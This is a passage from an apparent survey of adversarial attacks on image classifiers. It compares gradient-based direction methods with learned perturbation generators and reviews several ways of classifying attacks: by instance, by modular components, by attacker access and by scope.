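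The generators do slightly worse on the surrogate, as expected from an amortisation gap, and much better on unseen models. The size of their lead is doubtful, because the direction methods look unusually weak. In the same paper, the logit attack reached the target on 12.70 per cent of images when transferring from a ResNet-152 to DenseNet-121, whereas Zhao, Liu and Larson reached 72.5 per cent on DenseNet-121 from a ResNet-50 after 300 steps. If generators transfer better because their patterns have to work on many images, refining their output on the surrogate could also make it transfer worse.

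### Other ways to classify attacks

*Dual-Flow* divides attacks into instance-specific and instance-agnostic. This division nearly matches the one between direction methods and learned generators, with universal perturbations grouped with the generators. However, "instance-agnostic" is a misleading name for most generators, because their output depends on the image.

Another possible division separates attacks that modify an input from those that generate one from random noise. It can be useful for images made from scratch, which have no clean input and so no perturbation or budget, and someone must decide their correct label. But it splits similar methods. NAG turns random numbers into perturbations and adds them to real images, so it does both. The Boundary Attack often starts from noise, but it searches for a small change to a particular clean image.

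Sheatsley and colleagues break attacks into interchangeable parts. The "surface" supplies a direction and consists of a loss, a rule for combining gradients and a norm. The "traveler" moves the input and consists of an optimiser, an optional random start and an optional change of variables, such as Carlini and Wagner's tanh. Four losses, three combining rules, three norms, four optimisers and the two optional parts give 576 combinations, eight of which were known attacks.

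No combination was best at every budget, and the rankings also changed with the norm. On MNIST, the researchers compared how much perturbation each attack needed to bring accuracy below 1 per cent. The best new L2 attack needed half as much as the Carlini-Wagner attack, but the best new L-infinity attack needed only 8 per cent less than Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. These results suggest that the named attacks are a small and somewhat arbitrary selection of direction methods. The scheme covers the three directions well, as different choices of surface, but it has no component for a trained generator. One could use a surface to train a generator, but the optimiser would then change the network's weights instead of the input.

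Classifications by access ask what the attacker can learn about the model, as NIST's 2025 taxonomy does. In *The Attack Generator*, Assion, Schlicht and colleagues distinguish five levels, from full knowledge of the model to no access even to its answers. Both families appear at most levels:

| Access to the target model | Direction methods | Learned generators |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | PGD, Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool | ATN, AdvGAN |
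| Scores | Square Attack | AdvGAN with a distilled copy |
| Labels only | Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump | Possible with a surrogate trained on labels |
| None (transfer) | Momentum attacks, M-Attack | Relativistic generator, AnyAttack |

A single label such as "white-box" describes only part of an ATN attack, because the attacker needs access to the classifier only while training the generator. If a defender cuts off access after that, the ATN can still generate adversarial examples, but PGD would need a surrogate classifier.

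Assion and colleagues also classify perturbations by scope: for one image, for a particular context such as snowy roads, or for almost any image. Scope is distinct from amortisation, since an ATN can use weights learned from 128,000 images to produce a perturbation that works on only one.

Attacks in both families can also be targeted or untargeted. The same substitution makes an untargeted sign step or a generator's untargeted training loss targeted. Some goals don't fit clearly into either category. Assion and colleagues describe a "dynamic target", in which the attacker wants the pedestrians to disappear from a street scene's output while the rest stays the same. The ATN's reranking is similar because the desired output depends on the classifier's original prediction. An attacker could pursue the same goal with a direction method by using that output loss on each image separately.
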